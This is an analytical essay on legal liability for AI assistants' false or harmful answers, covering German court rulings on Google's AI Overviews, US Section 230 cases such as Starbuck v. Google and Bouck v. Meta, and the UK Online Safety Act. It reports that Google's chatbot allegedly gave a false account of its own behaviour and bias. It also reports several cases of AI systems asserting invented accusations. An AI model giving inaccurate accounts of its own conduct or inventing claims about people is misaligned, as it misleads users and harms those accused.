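The Court of Justice has decided in several cases how much a company may do with other people's material and still count as a neutral host. The distinction between a neutral and an active role comes from two trade mark cases, *Google France* (2010) and *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), according to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*. In *Google France*, advertisers had chosen luxury brands as keywords so that their advertisements would appear in searches for those brands. Google could keep its protection as a host if its role was "merely technical,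 automatic and passive". Taking payment did not disqualify it, but the judges considered it relevant whether Google had helped to write the advertisements or choose the keywords.

In the second case, the court held that eBay would have an active role if it helped sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them. The court was more lenient in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a copyright case. A video site can index uploads automatically, offer a search function and recommend videos without losing its protection. It loses that protection only if it knows about or controls the particular illegal material.

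So a host can sort and recommend material automatically, but it risks losing the safe harbour if it helps with the wording. An assistant does far more than help an advertiser with a few lines of text. This test may not even apply to its answers, because all three cases began with material that a customer had supplied. Under Recital 18, the safe harbours do not cover information that comes from the company itself, including anything developed under its editorial responsibility.

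OpenAI could respond that its users supply the information, since each answer results from automatically processing a user's question. This argument is reasonable when a user asks the assistant to translate or tidy up a letter that already accuses a builder of fraud, because the accusation is the user's and the model only changes the language. It is a bad argument when the user asks whether the builder is reliable, because the user has supplied only a name and a question, neither of which is defamatory.

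### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The most detailed of the German rulings is LG München I (2026), in which a regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) in Munich ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. Their evidence included a Google search on 20 January for the publishing house's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview above the results began with "yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a differently worded overview that also began with "yes".

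The overviews also listed typical features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do about it. They stated, for example, that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and often changed names and web addresses to avoid being identified. One overview described bills for services after telephone calls that had never taken place. It cited a law firm's warning for this claim, but the warning was about other businesses and did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those businesses.

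The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they submitted. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had again returned much the same accusations. Later overviews did include a warning not to confuse the publishing house with the dubious business.

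Google mainly argued that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, so it had to act only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaints had not shown one. It pointed to reviews in which customers complained about the publishing house's subscriptions and service. It also argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that readers know not to trust AI-generated text blindly.

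The judges decided that the overviews were Google's own content. The system had evaluated the search results and presented them in new words, under headings that appeared on none of the pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms. Above all, the overviews contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

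The theory is unusual because German courts had been lenient with search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a search engine does not have to check pages before listing them. The court reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine normally has no contact with the people who write the pages. LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can find what they need from ordinary search results and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

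The judges accepted that readers could check the links, but a person who makes a false statement is still responsible for it even if others could find out that it is false. They compared the overviews to newspaper front pages, where many people read only the headline and a headline can be unlawful by itself. They added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link to check them. This seems right, since the feature is meant to save people from reading the sources, and Google can hardly rely on them to do it anyway. Google still repeated after the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

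The judges were also concerned that victims might have nobody to sue. The publishers had no claim against the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never accused them of anything. If Google only had to react to obvious violations, it could leave a false claim online whenever disproving it took some investigation.

LG München I held that Google could not use the safe harbour in Article 6 of the DSA because it was not acting only as a host, and that the DSA allows national courts to issue injunctions in any case. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through the form. The ruling is therefore weaker authority for a victim who goes to court without first complaining to Google.

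The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000 or lead to its managers' detention. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany. They rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because the publishers had not shown that it was false to say they worked with a particular debt collector, and the other because the accusation did not appear in the overviews. Google has to pay 80 percent of the court costs.

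The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant on provisional evidence. Here, the court accepted a sworn statement as sufficient evidence that the publishers had no connection with the dubious businesses. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal, and no appeal decision had been reported by early December 2026.

The injunction also does not compensate the publishers. German courts can prohibit a statement even if nobody was at fault, but damages generally require at least negligence. The builder could probably stop an assistant from repeating the false claim of a conviction. To recover the value of the lost kitchen job, the builder would have to show that the company had been careless, for example by ignoring a complaint. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help, since it covers personal injury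 and damage to property or data, but not damage to reputation.

### Other German rulings

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier in a case about Grok, xAI's assistant, which answers users publicly from an account on the social network X. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the account had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaign group, receives government money. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI was responsible for the statement because the company had at least adopted it by presenting it on an account it operated. The judges did not accept that users would discount the statement because software had written it. They thought users would, if anything, give it more weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

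The Hamburg reasoning depends partly on the public account, and most conversations with an assistant have nothing like it. The Munich reasoning is more useful to the builder because it depends on how the software produced the text. In September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers users' questions in writing, much as ChatGPT does.

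The Aachen case resembles the builder's. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, explains that AI Mode had attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to a doctor, when they all concerned another former professor. The doctor complained to Google on the day he found out, but Google declined to act, and a letter from his lawyer didn't change that. The court prohibited the statements less than four weeks after he discovered them, relying on the Munich judgment and on Google's knowledge of the mistake.

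The Aachen judges remarked that Google could have presented the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. A first check like this can take little effort, but it is less convincing as a test of truth, because a language model may accept an objection whether or not it is justified, and a guilty person could object just as firmly.

A court in Frankfurt took a different approach in September 2025. It dismissed an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview on penis enlargement because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. But the judges thought that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses because Google dominates search. Companies could therefore use competition law against false AI-written text, as heise online's *Lawsuit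 against Google AI* points out. This would avoid the argument about whose words they are, but it would not help the builder against an assistant that dominates no market.

The ruling most favourable to Google came from Berlin, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application and called the two features merely a new format for search results. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising other people's pages and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They also reasoned that an overview's content depends on what others have published and that Google does not steer it.

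SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) says the underlying question in both cases is when a company has to treat AI output as its own statement. The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The trade mark claim could succeed only if Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication, and a company can make a statement without using a brand in that way. The Berlin judgment also did not depend on any mistake in the summaries, and the perfume company had made clear that its case did not rest on Google's failure to act on a complaint.

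The Berlin court thought people read an AI Overview as a digest of other people's pages, while the Munich court thought they read it as a self-contained answer that they have little reason to check. Neither court cited a survey, so both relied on their own idea of an average user. All five rulings come from regional courts in one country, and none of them binds the others.

### A faithful summary of a false page

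Now suppose a local blog falsely reports that the builder has a conviction for fraud. The assistant finds the post, summarises it accurately and links to it. The blogger made the error, but the user still cancels the contract.

The builder can make a good case that an accurate summary of the blog is the company's own statement too. LG München I relied partly on features that every AI-written answer shares, such as new wording and a new structure. Some of the claims in that case may really have come from customer reviews, but Google could not present them as other people's opinions, because it had reworded them and so adopted them as its own. An accurate summary of the blog also rewords its claims. Users usually cannot tell a faithful summary from an invented one without opening the link, and the Munich judges did not think readers should have to do that.

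The company's best reply is that most of the other Munich arguments fail here. Nobody invented anything, and the builder is still protected because he or she can sue the blogger. Comparing the answer with its source would reveal no error, because they match. To discover the mistake, the company would have to investigate whether the blogger was right, and the Federal Court of Justice did not require that kind of work from search engines. That court also urged restraint in finding that a company has adopted other people's content. LG Berlin II took the view that users already understand they are reading a summary of someone else's page.

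The wording of the answer should probably decide many such cases. An assistant describes a source if it writes that a local blog accuses the builder of fraud and that it found no court record, but it tells the user the accusation is true if it writes "Yes, the builder has a conviction for fraud" and adds a small link. The Munich overviews also presented claims as true, and the judges gave some weight to the opening "yes". A company can influence the wording by training the model to attribute serious accusations to their sources instead of repeating them as facts.

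The DSA's safe harbour for hosts would not protect the company even if the assistant carefully attributed its summary, because the blogger never asked the company to store anything. Any protection would have to come from national law. In Germany, a court that followed the Berlin reasoning might treat the summary like a search result, and the company would then have to act only after a complaint about a clear violation. If the company had received the builder's certificate of good conduct and the assistant still repeated the blog's accusation, the accuracy of the original summary would be a much weaker excuse.

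The assistant may also repeat an accusation it learned from the blog in training, years after the blogger deleted it, without linking to the blog or mentioning it. The company then cannot easily compare the answer with a source, and the builder may never find out that there was a blogger to sue. Such an answer is hard to describe as a new format for search results, so the argument that the company is responsible for it is stronger.

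## Does Section 230 protect an AI-written answer in the United States?

If the builder sued in the United States, the company behind the assistant could raise Section 230 as a defense. Many American lawyers doubt that it protects a company from liability for text its own model generated, but no appeals court has decided the question in a reported case.

### What the company has to show

A company that relies on Section 230(c)(1) has to show three things. It must provide or use an "interactive computer service". The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of some information. And the information must come from "another information content provider".

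An AI assistant easily qualifies as an interactive computer service, because the term covers services that give many users access to a server. A defamation claim treats the company as a publisher because it is about publishing, but other claims may not. The Ninth Circuit explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that judges must examine each claim separately, and that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would require a company to monitor other people's content. A claim that an assistant charged the wrong card is not about publishing.

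The difficult question is who provided the sentence about the builder. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so the same information can have more than one provider. If a blogger invents the conviction and the assistant company helps develop the accusation, Section 230 doesn't protect the company just because the blogger invented it.

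Congress did not define "development", and courts can't read the word too broadly. Every website develops its users' posts in some sense, for example by formatting them, so a broad reading would leave no website with a defence under Section 230.

### Material contribution

Courts therefore ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, from 2008, about a website for people who wanted to share a home. The website made users select from menus their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to hide listings. As Gray and Block explain, the judges found that the website was directly involved in developing the allegedly discriminatory content, so Section 230 did not protect that part. Section 230 did protect the website for what users wrote in an open comments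 box, even though some asked for white housemates.

Roommates.com lost its Section 230 defence but still won the case, because the same court held four years later that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a housemate.

The 2008 judgment also contains an example that fits AI-written summaries well. A website that corrects the spelling in a defamatory post keeps its defence, but a website that deletes the word "not" from a user's statement that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit created the libel.

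Search engines have done well under this test. They choose pages, rank them and show extracts, but any accusation in an extract comes from the page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man had searched Google for his own name and found a result that ran together two entries from a list of court cases, one about indecency with a child and the other about his own lawsuit against the makers of Pringles. A reader could easily have taken him for the offender. The appeals court still ruled for Google because its software, though it had removed spaces and changed the font, had added nothing to the text.

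Another appeals court went further in *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019). Fraudulent locksmiths had given vague or false locations on their websites, and Google's software turned these into pins on a map. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because the misleading information came from the locksmiths and the software treated honest and dishonest businesses alike. This may be the most useful precedent for an AI company because the court protected Google even though its software had converted the locksmiths' information into a new form instead of quoting it.

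Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2019, an appeals court in New York held that it protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested content from Hamas. In 2024, an appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's selection of videos for a particular user was TikTok's own speech. A child in that case had died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The judges suggested that a video the child had searched for might be different, so the ruling may not apply to ordinary search results.

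### From a link to an invention

An assistant can tell the user about the supposed conviction in several ways, and the model contributes more to some than to others.

| What the user sees | Where the accusation comes from | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a blog post that accuses the builder of fraud | The blogger | Almost certainly |
| A quotation from the post | The blogger | Very probably |
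| An accurate summary of the post | The blogger, but in the model's words | Disputed |
| A claim that confuses the builder with a convicted person of the same surname | Accurate pages that the model combined wrongly | Probably not |
| A conviction that no page mentions | The model | Very probably not |

A quotation is much like a search extract. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, includes a Texas case about republished news articles. The appeals court said the law generally bars defamation claims against an entity that "merely passively permits" the republishing of someone else's content. The company might still lose if the model quoted only the words "convicted of fraud" from a sentence saying that the builder was never convicted of fraud, because omitting "never" reverses the meaning, just as omitting "not" would.

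It is harder to say whether Section 230 protects an accurate summary of the blogger's statement. The company can argue that the statement is unlawful because it is false, that the blogger alone is responsible for the falsehood, and that the model only changed the wording, much as Google's software changed an address into a pin. The builder can answer that the definition covers anyone who creates information "in part", and that the model wrote every word of the summary. Gray and Block support the builder's side, comparing AI Overviews to an academic's review of other people's studies, which is still the academic's own work.

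The company has the better argument under the existing cases, because the test concerns what makes the content unlawful, not who chose the words. But that argument depends on the summary being faithful to its source in substance as well as in wording. Gray and Block describe an AI Overview that advised people to eat a small rock every day. It cited an engineering software company's repost of an article from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The overview kept fairly close to the text but presented a joke as medical advice. Similarly, a model that reads "a local blogger claims the builder is a fraud" and writes "the builder is a fraud" has left out the attribution, which gave readers a reason to be careful.

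When the model confuses two people, the company will rely on *O'Kroley*, where the search result was misleading for much the same reason. But Google displayed text from the list, with a visible gap in it, whereas the assistant writes a new sentence asserting that the builder committed the crime, an accusation that appears on none of the pages the model combined.

If the model made up the accusation entirely, the company can argue only that the model learned to write from other people's text, or that the user's question prompted the answer. Neither the text nor the question contained any accusation against the builder.

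### The arguments for and against protection

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI and defamation since 2023, relies mainly on the definition. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he argues that someone in the builder's position would be suing the company over information the company itself provided. Congress chose to protect intermediaries that pass on other people's messages, but not companies that create messages nobody had expressed before. Volokh therefore thinks Google could be liable for its AI's answers, though not for its ordinary search results.

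He shares the Munich judges' concern that victims might otherwise have nobody to sue. This is a good argument about inventions and mix-ups, but it does not apply to an accurate summary, because the builder can sue the blogger. Section 230 also often leaves people without a remedy in practice, because the author of a post may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT because it responds to users' prompts using material that others wrote, much as a search engine does. Supporters of protection can also point to another definition in Section 230, which counts providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" as interactive computer services. Congress evidently expected some protected services to digest other people's writing, which includes summarizing it.

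These words only determine who can claim the defence, and hardly anyone denies that an assistant company can. A court must still decide whose information a particular sentence is, because a company can run an interactive computer service and also provide some of the content itself. The words do support reading "development" narrowly, since Congress would have had little reason to include services that digest content if digesting it always removed their protection.

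Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same words in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He mentioned AI-written poetry and polemics as content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that he suggested chatbots would not have protection. But he was stating an assumption while questioning a lawyer, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His examples were also easier to classify than a summary of a blog post, which is much closer to digesting than a poem is.

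Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, agree with Volokh. Cox said in 2023 that the law "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content in dispute (Brown 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Both men oppose extending the law to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is not fit for AI*. Judges may give little weight to what legislators say 27 years after a vote, but Cox and Wyden have usually defended Section 230 against attempts to narrow it.

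Miers has since moved closer to their position. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the developers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now wants a new kind of immunity designed for generative AI.

She also rejects the idea that the chatbot could be the "other" information content provider, separate from the company that runs it. Under that theory, a company could build a product, publish what it writes and then blame the product. The law also defines an information content provider as a "person or entity", a term that doesn't fit software that cannot be sued well.

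A more serious problem is that the user may help create the answer. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding the company liable if somebody spends an hour getting round an assistant's safeguards until it calls the builder a criminal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators. That wouldn't help the company under the present definition, because someone who creates information in part is still a provider of it. The company would do better to argue that it was not at fault.

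Opponents of protection disagree about which answers it should exclude. Volokh's argument concerns accusations that a model makes "out of text that entirely lacks such accusations", which leaves room to protect an accurate summary. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, thinks the company's argument about remixing other people's text should fail where the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. Gray and Block would withhold protection from summaries as well. By contrast, Miers's 2023 argument would protect most answers, perhaps including some that contain invented claims, because every answer derives from a prompt and training data.

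### The lawsuits over false answers

People had filed at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States by 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The best-known ones have centered on defamation law or court procedure, and none has produced a reported ruling on Section 230.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely written, in an answer to a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes and the journalist did not believe the answer. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything. The warnings helped OpenAI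 much more than similar arguments helped Google in Munich.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to the builder's situation. Wolf River installs solar panels in Minnesota, and in late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it. Wolf River says in its complaint that none of the pages cited in Google's AI Overview contained the claim.

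The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Unlike Walters, Wolf River appears to have evidence of real losses. It also appears not to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove that Google knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts.

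Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in the Delaware Superior Court over 22 statements by its AI products (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). They include accusations of sexual assault, a claim that he has a criminal record, and a story that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says all the statements are false, and Google does not contend that they are true. He complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024 and sent letters to its legal department in 2025.

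On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck did not adequately allege damage, publication to other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion, and it accepted for the purposes of that motion that an AI answer can be defamatory. Delaware courts let a case continue at this stage if success is merely possible, so the ruling does not indicate that Starbuck will win.

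Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output, which allegedly stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people its executives disagree with. Google replied that Starbuck can hardly rely on this output when most of his complaint is about how often the chatbot is wrong. Judge Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google's point is strong, because a language model can produce a false explanation of its own behaviour as easily as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

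Another lawsuit, in federal court in Illinois, concerns an AI Overview that allegedly described a man as serving a life sentence for several murders. Google's motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

An AI company that believes in the Section 230 defence may still prefer to win on other grounds, as OpenAI did, because losing on Section 230 would give every later claimant a precedent. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2025) drew a different conclusion about Character.AI, a chatbot company that had not raised Section 230 in a case against it, and suggested that the company didn't believe in the defence.

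### AI-written advertisements

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads that used the names of well-known business figures. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to promote an advertiser's message.

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the fraudsters' "inspiration", but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". If other judges agree, Section 230 will not protect a company from liability for an accusation its AI invented just because a user asked a question.

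On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230. The claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. Seeborg regarded the algorithms as neutral tools that the fraudsters had misused. Smith, Mottahed and Fisher (2026), in *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*, use the two cases to illustrate how the law is changing.

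Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case in June because federal law bars certain state-law claims over false statements connected with buying securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made false statements of its own, but that argument brought their claims within the bar. The builder would not have this problem, because defamation law covers a defendant's own false statements.

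*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the March ruling may mean Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies exactly from its index or from the user. That reading would exclude even accurate summaries. The ruling can also be read more narrowly, because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements that deceived them. It came from one trial judge, who had to assume that the allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts.

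Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to AI-written output, though she is not neutral, because she represents Starbuck against Google. But Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on keeping the protection, described the position similarly in August. Its paper *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) treats protection for AI summaries and chatbot answers as a question that courts have yet to decide. The paper also mentions a 2024 ruling in favour of X, in which the court held that a website does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. Using a model to remove users' posts is therefore less legally risky for a company than using one to write its own text.

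### Why the timing of the defence matters

A company with a valid Section 230 defense wants a judge to accept it early. Otherwise, the company has to hand over documents and provide witnesses, and it may spend more on lawyers than it would on a settlement. The *Roommates.com* judges worried that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every such case to the end.

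In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, weakened that protection. Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media to be addictive to young people. The trial judge had dismissed some of the claims under Section 230 and let others go ahead, and Meta wanted to appeal before the trials. American courts normally allow an appeal only once a case is over. They make an exception for a few rights that a later appeal could not protect, such as a government official's right not to stand trial.

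The judges held that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but no right to avoid a trial. Meta's best argument was a provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under state laws that conflict with Section 230. The judges replied that this provision determines which law applies, and that Congress has written "immune from suit" into other laws when it wanted to give a right to avoid trial. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

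Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230 exists to get lawsuits dismissed early, because the threat of a long lawsuit is enough to make a website delete lawful speech. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that small services will suffer more than Meta, which can afford to defend itself.

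They are right about the costs, but the ruling still lets trial judges dismiss a claim at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. When a judge refuses, companies can no longer appeal immediately without permission. They can still ask the judge for that permission, although Meta had already tried this without success in another part of the litigation. State courts can follow their own rules. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed Meta an immediate appeal on Section 230 and then rejected its defence, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

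The ruling could mean that the first important appeal over AI-written answers comes from a case that an AI company won. If a federal judge in California refuses to apply Section 230 to a chatbot, the company must usually wait until the case ends to appeal, and many cases settle before then. If the judge applies Section 230 and dismisses the whole case, the claimant can appeal at once.

### What users upload, build and share

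Section 230 gives the strongest protection for material that users supply. If a user uploads a letter that falsely accuses the builder of fraud, the company that stores the letter has a defence. Unlike a European host, it keeps that defence even if the builder complains and proves that the letter is wrong.

The protection also covers claims other than defamation. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Joan Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), a child's guardian sued Snap, Verizon and Apple over material created by a man that reached the child. The court dismissed the claims against the companies, even though they were framed as negligence or defective design. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that the content "was created entirely by" the man.

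In a character or custom assistant, a user writes the name, personality and instructions, and the model writes the conversation. Section 230 should protect the company for what the user wrote. If a competitor creates a custom assistant that merely repeats an accusation from its instructions, the company can argue, much as in Europe, that the competitor supplied the accusation. If the model adds a date, a court and a prison sentence, the reasoning in *Bouck* suggests that those details are the company's own. The same distinction would apply to the notes an assistant saves in its memory.

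Section 230 may also protect a user who shares an answer. The law covers any "provider or user" of an interactive computer service, so a user who sends the neighbours a link can argue that the accusation came from another information content provider, the AI company. A finding that the company helped create the accusation would strengthen this argument and weaken the company's own Section 230 defence. The user's argument would fail if the user helped develop the accusation, for instance by asking the assistant to make the builder sound like a criminal.

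Copyright has separate rules, because Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law. Section 512(c) of the Copyright Act contains a safe harbour for material that a company stores at a user's direction, and Section 512(d) contains one for links and other tools that direct users to material. Both require the company to remove material, or disable access to it, promptly after a proper complaint. These safe harbours could cover a pirated book that a user uploads to an assistant, or an assistant's link to a website that hosts one, but Congress wrote none for text or images that a model generates. A company without a safe harbour can still win on other grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google gave up its safe harbour defence in a case about advertisements for counterfeit textbooks after the Supreme Court narrowed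 liability for other people's infringement.

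## Why could the UK regulator investigate Grok on X but not the Grok app?

In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's assistant, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though xAI's technology generates the images in both places.

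Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly to limit how illegal and harmful content spreads between users and turns up in searches. When an assistant makes an image for one person without searching the web, the image has not spread between users or turned up in a search. Ofcom can act only if the Act covers both the service and the particular content.

### Three ways into the Act

An assistant counts as a user-to-user service if its users can encounter each other's content. In November 2024, Ofcom sent online companies an open letter on how this rule applies to generative AI. It did so after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users had made chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. According to *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing,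 the letter counted assistants with group chats and sites where users publish chatbots they have built as user-to-user services. Taylor Wessing would not count an app like Replika, where each user talks to an AI companion alone.

Sharing a chat by link probably counts too. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a person can be a user of a service without registering, so the neighbours who open the chat about the builder are probably users of the assistant. In the EU, the same link would not usually make the assistant an online platform.

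UK law defines a search service as one that lets people search more than one website or database. The EU definition is narrower, so an assistant that searches a dozen medical websites is a search service in the UK but not in the EU.

Assistants that get their results from another company's search engine are harder to classify. The Act does not treat a search engine as part of a service if somebody else controls it, and Taylor Wessing asks whether some AI companies are merely customers of a search engine. In most cases the AI company probably does run a search service, because the Act describes the operations of a search engine as enabling users to make search requests and generating responses to them. An assistant company does both, even if another company owns the index.

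The Act also covers services that themselves publish pornographic images, video or audio, and Ofcom includes chatbots that can generate such material. For these services, Parliament did address the question of authorship that divides European and American lawyers, by treating a company that makes an automated tool available on the service as having control over whatever the tool generates. But the company's main duty is only to keep children out with highly effective age checks. Ofcom has investigated Novi, which offers an AI companion chatbot, over checks of this kind, but such an investigation doesn't cover what the chatbot produces for adults.

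Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirmed that a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. For example, a homework helper that answers only from its training, talks to one person at a time and cannot produce pornography has no duties under the Act, even if many children use it.

### Why a regulated assistant can write unregulated text

Even if an assistant falls within the Act, the main duties on illegal content and content harmful to children apply to only some of its output. In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that they cover AI-generated content only if users share it with each other ("user-generated" content) or encounter it in or via search results ("search content").

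The table applies both tests to some examples.

| What happens | Is the service in the Act? | Do the main duties cover the content? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without search, sharing or pornography explains how to commit a fraud | No | No |
| An assistant searches the web and summarises pages that explain the fraud | Yes | Probably |
| The same assistant explains the fraud from training | Yes | No |
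| A user of an assistant with group chats makes a sexual image of a colleague in a private chat | Yes | Probably not, though age checks may apply |
| The user posts the image in a group chat | Yes | Yes |
| A user talks to a character that another user published | Yes | Disputed |

The summary of the web pages is only "probably" covered because section 57 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines search results as what the search engine shows someone in response to "a search request made by the user". In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts that this includes results from searches the chatbot makes on the user's behalf. Even if it does, he thinks the duties extend only to what the chatbot finds, not to what the model generates.

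Taylor Wessing points out that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's content. The Act also defines searching as search "by any means", including typed text and speech, which easily covers a question to an assistant. Under Rei-Anderson's reading, the search duties would apply to little of an assistant's output, because an assistant rewrites most of what it finds. But his doubts are more persuasive when the model adds a claim to a summary that appears on none of the pages.

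Section 57 also covers the page a user opens by clicking a citation, but not pages the user opens from there. It exempts news publishers' websites and full copies of their articles. An assistant's summary of a news article is neither, so the duties could cover the summary even though they do not cover the article.

Ofcom said in its 2024 letter that anything written by a chatbot a user has made, such as a character or custom assistant, is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this questionable, because content counts as user-generated only if another user may encounter it, and normally only one person reads a conversation with a chatbot.

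The answer depends on which user "generated" the reply. Taylor Wessing notes that content still counts as a user's when they produce it with an automated tool. Ofcom is right if that user is the person who built and published the character, because someone else then encounters the reply. Rei-Anderson is right if that user is the person chatting, because nobody else sees it. Ofcom's reading suits a character whose creator instructed it to encourage self-harm, but it is less convincing if the creator wrote two harmless sentences and the model produced the encouragement itself.

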